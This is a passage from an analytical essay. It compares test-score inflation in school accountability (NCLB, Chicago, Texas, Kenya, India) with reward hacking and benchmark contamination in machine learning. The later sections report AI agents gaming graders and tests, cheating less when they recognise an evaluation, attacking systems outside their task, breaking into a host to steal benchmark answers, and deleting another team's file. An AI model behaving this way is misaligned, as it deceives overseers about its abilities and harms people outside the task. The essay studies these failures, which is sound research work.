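| Four states, mathematics, 1992–2003 | 0.09 a year | 0.05 a year |
| Four states, reading, 1992–2003 | 0.06 a year | 0.02 a year |

Less than a fifth of New York's gain showed up on NAEP, but more than half of the four states' gain in mathematics did. These fractions are rough, because NAEP does not follow any one state's curriculum and pupils have less reason to try hard on it. Klein and colleagues argued that low effort should not affect the comparison much, since it should be similar from year to year. There does not seem to be a standard rate of inflation for correcting every state's results.

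Some programmes did worse. ASCD, an American association for educators, describes a study of Chicago by Brian Jacob. He found that scores on the city's high-stakes test rose by 0.30 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.20 in reading between 1993 and 2000, but the same pupils made no such gains on a low-stakes state exam.

### Did NCLB raise achievement?

A gain on NAEP may be real without being a result of high-stakes testing. In Texas, for example, eighth-grade mathematics scores on NAEP rose only slightly faster than they did nationally. To estimate NCLB's effect, Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob (2011) compared states that already held schools accountable for test scores before 2002 with states that did not. The law changed little in the first group, so if it worked, NAEP scores should have improved more, compared with their earlier trend, in the second.

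Dee and Jacob found that mathematics scores on NAEP rose more in states that were new to accountability than in states that already had it. Ho and Polikoff put the effect at around a quarter of a standard deviation in elementary school, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. Dee and Jacob found no similar gain in reading. Inflation on the state tests cannot explain the mathematics result, because they used NAEP, but the result could still be wrong if something else changed around 2002 in the states that were new to accountability. In 2015, Wong and colleagues made a similar comparison and also found gains in mathematics, along with weak evidence of a gain in elementary reading.

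Nichols, Glass and Berliner (2012; also summarised by ASCD), however, looked at ten years of results in 25 states and found that greater testing pressure had not produced better NAEP scores. Only fourth-grade mathematics improved after NCLB, and more slowly than before. But progress might have slowed even more without the law, so the slowdown doesn't show that the law had no effect. Dee and Jacob tried to deal with this problem by comparing states.

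Reviews of the evidence also disagree. In 2011 the National Research Council, which advises the American government, judged that test-based incentives generally had small effects on low-stakes test scores, and in several programmes effects close to zero. Ho and Polikoff's 2025 review is more favourable, concluding that school accountability often raises average achievement, especially in mathematics and the early grades, but does little to close gaps between groups of pupils. They attribute the disagreement partly to newer studies and partly to the meaning of "small", since they consider an effect of 0.2 standard deviations substantial.

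Many of the newer studies compare schools that narrowly missed a target with schools that narrowly met it. The two groups should be nearly identical except for the pressure on them. Ho and Polikoff report gains from this pressure in North Carolina, Wisconsin and Kentucky, almost no effect in Louisiana and Michigan, and zero or negative effects in New York State. But NAEP does not produce scores for individual schools, so these studies usually have to rely on the high-stakes tests themselves. These studies can show that pressure raised scores, but not how much of the rise was inflation. The comparisons based on NAEP are better evidence of the size of the real gain under NCLB.

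### Bonuses for teachers, and pupils' later earnings

Randomised trials give a cleaner test of incentives, because chance alone decides which schools get them. Paul Glewwe, Nauman Ilias and Michael Kremer (2010) ran a trial in 100 Kenyan primary schools. In half, teachers could win prizes if their pupils did well on the district's exams. Scores rose on those exams but not on exams that carried no prizes, and the gains disappeared after the programme ended. Teachers were absent as often as before and set no more homework, but they held more test preparation sessions.

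Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman (2011) got a very different result in government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh, India. Teachers received bonuses based on their pupils' average improvement in mathematics and language. After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead of those in the comparison schools by 0.27 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.17 in language. They did better on both routine questions and questions that required understanding. They were also ahead in science and social studies, which didn't count towards the bonuses.

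The model of a teacher who divides effort among several tasks would predict losses in the unrewarded subjects. The Indian result makes sense if the bonuses increased teachers' total effort, or if better reading and arithmetic helped pupils in their other lessons. The Indian tests may also have mattered, because they included unfamiliar questions that were hard to drill for. Two trials in different countries can't settle which explanation is right, but they do show that paying for scores inflates them in some cases and not in others.

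Another way to check whether a gain is real is to follow the pupils into adulthood. David Deming and colleagues (2016) did this for Texas high school pupils from the 1990s. As Ho and Polikoff report, schools at risk of a "Low Performing" label raised their pupils' scores on the high-stakes exams. Those pupils were later more likely to attend and finish college, and they earned more at 25. Coaching alone seems unlikely to explain these later outcomes.

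Accountability had a negative effect in higher-performing schools. Deming and colleagues attributed this to schools moving weak pupils into categories exempt from the test, such as special education. A school close to failing had to teach its weakest pupils, while a better school could improve its rating by excluding them from the test. Both kinds of school were under the same state system and used the same exams, so high stakes alone do not determine what happens to pupils.

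### Putting the audit inside the test

NAEP can show that a state's scores are inflated, but not which schools are responsible. In 2010 Koretz and Anton Béguin proposed self-monitoring tests, which mix audit questions into the high-stakes test. Some would cover parts of the subject that the test usually leaves out, and others would cover familiar material in an unfamiliar way. For example, if pupils always have to calculate the result from an amount and a percentage, an audit question might have them calculate the percentage from the amount and the result. A school probably has inflated scores if its pupils do well on the usual questions but unexpectedly badly on the audit questions.

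The audit questions may be harder, so the difference in scores does not directly measure inflation. Researchers have to compare a school's difference with those at other schools, or with results from pupils who were under less pressure.

Koretz's team received a five-year federal grant in 2011 to develop such tests, and New York State let them try out new designs, according to the Institute of Education Sciences' *Developing More Effective Test-Based Accountability by Improving Validity Under High-Stakes Conditions*. The team published results from three pilot studies in 2016 and concluded, in Ho and Polikoff's summary, that the method was promising in theory but faced serious practical obstacles. A state test has little room for extra questions. Test makers also often leave out a topic because it is expensive to test, so good audit questions on it will be expensive too.

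The economist Derek Neal suggested using two tests instead of one. The first would measure progress, so it would stay much the same from year to year, and it would have no consequences for teachers or schools. The second would be used to judge them, and its topics and formats could change completely each year because nobody would need to compare its scores over time. Teachers would then find it hard to prepare students for the second test by teaching anything narrower than the curriculum.

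## How well does the comparison with machine learning hold?

Specification gaming happens when an AI system satisfies its literal objective without doing what its designers intended. In 2016 OpenAI trained a system to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners and rewarded it with the game's points, which players earn by hitting targets along the course. The system learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same targets each time they reappeared. It outscored human players without finishing the race. This was reward hacking, the kind of specification gaming in which a system gets a high score from its reward or grader in an unintended way.

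Developers reward such proxies because they can't easily measure what they want. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives the examples of user ratings for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and unit tests for working code. A unit test is a small automatic check, which a model can pass by writing a correct program or by recognising the test's inputs and printing the expected outputs.

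### Who draws the comparison

The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein compared teaching to the test to overfitting in a 2022 essay. A model overfits when it keeps improving on its training examples but stops improving on new ones. Sohl-Dickstein went further than Goodhart, arguing that if people optimise a measure effectively enough, the thing it stands for gets worse. His examples included schools that teach pupils to answer test-like questions and neglect the underlying skills.

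In the earlier ten-topic example, only the case where mastery of the untested topics fell to 30 per cent fits this stronger claim. In the other two cases the score was inflated, but pupils still knew more than before. The NAEP mathematics gains under NCLB look more like those two cases.

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) compare reward functions with regulations, which also set measurable thresholds and exceptions and often leave their purpose partly unstated. They rebuilt 32 real sets of rules as simulations, leaving out the amendments that had closed known loopholes, and trained a model to maximise its score under each. Whenever the model exploited a loophole, they banned that strategy and continued training. It rediscovered 61 per cent of the known loopholes, although nobody had told it to look for any.

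Without the extra training, the same model found 54 per cent when the researchers sampled as many answers from it. It may have read about some of these loopholes, so the headline figure overstates what the training added. The resemblance to school accountability is still close, because the Texas schools that moved weak pupils into exempt categories also followed the rules in a way that defeated their purpose.

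### Developers who tune and models that cheat

People use the school analogy for two different problems in machine learning. A developer may tune a model to do well on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing models, or a model may learn to get a high training reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

| In schools | Developer tuning to a benchmark | Model gaming its reward |
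|---|---|---|
| Domain | The abilities the benchmark stands for | The intended task |
| High-stakes test | Public benchmark | Reward or automatic grader |
| Reallocation | More training on the benchmark's kinds of task | More effort on whatever the grader checks |
| Coaching | Training on the benchmark's question formats | Exploiting quirks of the grader, such as a preference for long answers |
| Cheating | Training on the test questions | Tampering with the tests or the scorer |
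| Audit test | Fresh questions of similar difficulty | A fresh check of the intended result |
| Usually the teacher does the gaming | The developer does it | The model does it |

NIST, the American standards agency, distinguishes loopholes in training tasks from loopholes in evaluations. A loophole in an evaluation misleads whoever reads the score, while one in a training task can also change the model, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earned the reward.

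### Fresh benchmarks

Tuning a model to a benchmark is the closer match to teaching to the test, and researchers have checked for it with something much like an audit test. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems that OpenAI published online in 2021, so later models could have been trained on its questions and answers. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues had people write about 1,200 new problems of similar difficulty, called GSM1k. They then compared models' scores on the two sets, much as the 1991 district study compared students' scores on a familiar test and an unfamiliar one.

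Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little sign of a drop. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K questions tended to drop more, which suggests that they had partly memorised the benchmark. But even those models solved many of the new problems, so their original scores also reflected some real ability.

Once test questions are public, they soon stop being new to models. In *MathArena* (2025), Mislav Balunović and colleagues therefore tested models on mathematics competitions soon after they took place. They found strong signs that models had already seen questions from the 2024 round of AIME, an American competition. The best models still did well on some harder competitions from 2025. As with the state tests and NAEP, contamination had inflated some scores, but much of the progress was real.

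### Hardt's defence of benchmarks

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), accepts that benchmarks invite gaming but argues that they have still driven progress. Part of his explanation is that researchers mostly use benchmarks to find out which of two models is better, and a benchmark can do that even if its scores are misleading.

His main evidence comes from image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a benchmark that researchers had been competing on for years. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in nearly the same order, and gains on the old test corresponded to even larger gains on the new one. Recht and colleagues thought the drop came from slightly harder images rather than from years of tuning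 to the old test.

A benchmark can still rank models correctly when every model's score is inflated by about the same amount. If three models score 90, 85 and 80 and each loses 10 points on fresh questions, their order stays the same. If they lose 15, 2 and 0 points, their scores become 75, 83 and 80, and the first model drops to last place. Schools in the 1991 study looked more like the second case, because the gap between the two tests varied a lot from school to school.

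Language models can have the same problem. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), by Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Hardt, found that newer models seemed better than older ones partly because their developers had trained them more on the kinds of task in the benchmarks. Much of the newer models' advantage disappeared when every model got the same extra training on those tasks before being tested.

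This remedy amounts to giving every pupil the same test preparation, and it works for ranking. But an employer could not learn from the scores how much mathematics a school leaver knows, nor could a hospital learn how often a model will make mistakes. Measuring the level of ability still requires something like an audit test.

### How often do models cheat?

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* provides current measurements of reward hacking. The company, which tests AI safety, ran 20 models as agents that used tools to carry out tasks on their own, and averaged each model's rate of cheating over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent.

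*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the highest cheating rates for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 62.8 per cent, and xAI's Grok 4.7, at 50.9 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both had a rate of 4.1 per cent. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. The estimates are imprecise, with a range of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Opus 5.5, but the uncertainty is small compared with the gap between the best and worst models. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

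The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its tests of hacking ability, where models are allowed to attack only certain targets. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked tried to cheat at least some of the time. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked systems outside the task. AISI used another AI model to review the records and treats its figures as a minimum, because the reviewer may have missed some attempts.

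More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often than less capable ones, which AISI took as a sign that training methods matter as well as ability. The Gray Swan results also suggest that developers can reduce cheating a great deal, at least in tests. According to The Decoder, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark in July 2026 broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the benchmark's solutions. But Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents already had a cheat and spent days trying to make the scorer accept it.

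### Do low cheating scores carry over?

A low score is less reassuring if the model behaves well because it recognises the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment on this in a single environment designed to tempt models into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs. When the prompt began with a sentence saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same sentence made little difference to Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent.

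peralice calls the work very tentative. The added sentence also told the model that someone was judging its behaviour, which might work as a hint to follow the rules. Still, it did not forbid anything, and the model cheated much less after reading it. If a model can recognise tests without such a sentence, its cheating rate in a test may be lower than its rate in ordinary use.

Results also depend on the choice of test. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 scored the same in Gray Swan's scenarios, but on a benchmark that peralice's group is developing, Fable cheated about 10 per cent of the time and Opus about 30 per cent. Fable also exploited a flaw in the scorer for a public programming task.

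Agents may also behave differently in groups. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat, so testing them alone would have missed most of the cheating. When the record showed that the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent cheated, and 34 per cent still did so after an AI reviewer had rejected it.

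OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The card covers an earlier model than the one with Gray Swan's lowest score, but the warning applies to any low failure rate from a limited set of tests.

### What the grader wants

A model that never cheats may still behave well only because it expects a grader to reward it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 model that had received no safety training, saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, a method in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever scores well.

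The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents with opposite claims. One copy learned that the grader preferred one way of writing a loop in a program and that users preferred another. The other copy learned the reverse. It is as if two identical schools heard opposite rumours about what the examiners liked. As Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, they then compared how often the two copies used the first style:

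grader gap = rate when only the grader prefers it − rate when only the users prefer it

If the first copy uses the style 70 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed its users would have a negative gap. The comparison needs two copies because training on documents about a style might make the model use it more often, regardless of who was supposed to prefer it.

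The gap tended to grow as o3's training went on. The team also tested honesty with a task the model could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. A version from late in training broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded completing the task, and 9 per cent when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent.

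The results may not apply to o3 as OpenAI released it, since safety training came later. But they show that a good score can depend on what the model predicts the grader will reward. Højmark and colleagues call this reward-seeking and distinguish it from reward hacking. A model might learn to skip difficult unit tests out of habit, without predicting anything about a grader. A reward-seeking model might also behave well, as long as the grader rewards good behavior.

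### Where the comparison breaks down

A teacher who drills pupils on last year's questions knows that the school wants them to learn mathematics, but does it anyway because of the pressure to raise scores. The system that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing game had no understanding of a race's purpose, and nobody at OpenAI wanted the boat to go in circles. The system tried many actions, and training strengthened those that earned points. Teachers' motives therefore can't explain how this behaviour arose.

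The difference is less clear for recent language models. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes models that exploited bugs in scoring code even though they showed awareness that users would not want this. AISI also found cases where a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. These models seem to know the intended goal, as a teacher does, but training may still have given them the habit of ignoring it. They also don't risk losing a job as a teacher does, although the reward itself could be counted as a form of pressure.

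In the 1991 study, teachers had inflated the scores, but their pupils took the audit test. When a model games its reward, the same model takes the audit, and if it recognises the audit, it may stop cheating until it is over. An AI audit therefore needs to look like ordinary work as well as contain new questions, which can reveal memorised answers.

Another difference is that school hours are limited, whereas a developer can often train a larger model or train for longer. Sohl-Dickstein noted that very large models often fit their training examples without getting worse on new ones. He illustrated this by fitting curves to ten points. A curve with four adjustable numbers followed the points roughly. One with ten passed through every point but swung wildly in between, while one with 10,000 passed through every point smoothly. Schools have no comparable way to escape the trade-off by adding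 capacity.

### How much scarcity still matters

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that AI systems face a trade-off anyway, because each answer uses a limited amount of computation. They adapt Holmström and Milgrom's model of a worker with several tasks. In their version, the weight an AI agent gives to each aspect of quality depends on λ, a number between 0 and 1 that describes how far the grader drives its behaviour:

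- weight on a measured aspect = λ × grader's weight + (1 − λ) × true weight
- weight on an unmeasured aspect = (1 − λ) × true weight

Suppose two aspects are equally important, each with a true weight of 1, and the grader measures only one, also with a weight of 1. If λ is 0.5, the agent gives the measured aspect a weight of 1 and the unmeasured one a weight of 0.5. If quality also rises with the square root of effort, the agent will split its effort 80:20 instead of the ideal 50:50, and total quality will be about 5 per cent below the maximum.

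Wang and Huang prove that some loss of this kind is unavoidable under their assumptions. They call it reward hacking, but the equivalent term for schools is reallocation. The proof does not imply that an agent must tamper with a scorer or break rules, so it is compatible with Gray Swan's finding of almost no cheating by some models. The loss may also be small, as in the example.

They also argue that the problem grows as agents get more tools, because tools can interact. Ten tools make 45 pairs and 20 tools make 190. If each tool and each pair needs one check, the total rises from 55 to 210. An evaluator who runs five checks per tool would cover 91 per cent of them with ten tools but only 48 per cent with 20, just as a school test would cover a smaller share of a subject if the subject grew faster than the test.

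But the proof assumes that the grader always leaves out the same things. Developers could instead vary what they check in ways the model can't predict, as in a school test with randomly drawn topics. Wang and Huang also consider a grader that judges the whole result with a single score, and object that one number loses too much information. A single score can still give the right incentives if it rises and falls with everything the developer cares about, but building such a grader is hard.

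### The Goodhart and Campbell regimes

Wang and Huang distinguish two kinds of gaming. In what they call the Goodhart regime, an agent takes the evaluation as it is and shifts effort towards what it measures. In the Campbell regime, the agent also spends effort on making the evaluation worse, by producing work that is harder to judge. Better evaluation helps in the Goodhart regime, but in the Campbell regime a capable agent might weaken the evaluation faster than its designers can improve it.

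Wang and Huang conjecture that an agent moves from the first regime to the second once it passes some threshold of capability. Honest work brings diminishing gains, so at some point the agent may gain more from manipulation. If the change is sharp enough, making the agent more capable could leave its developers worse off. Their argument for this is partial. It relies on stronger assumptions than their main result, and they have not proved that the threshold exists in general.

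The names fit the history only loosely. Campbell's law also covers the neglect that Wang and Huang attribute to Goodhart's law, and in Goodhart's own example nobody was shifting effort to make a target look good.

AISI found no clear trend between cheating and capability, which does not support the idea of a threshold, though it did not measure whether models were making their work harder to judge. The evidence from schools also fits that idea poorly, since the extra cheating in Chicago came from low-achieving classrooms. Teachers there may have cheated because honest teaching could not raise scores fast enough, whereas Wang and Huang's agent starts manipulating because it is so capable that further honest work gains it little.
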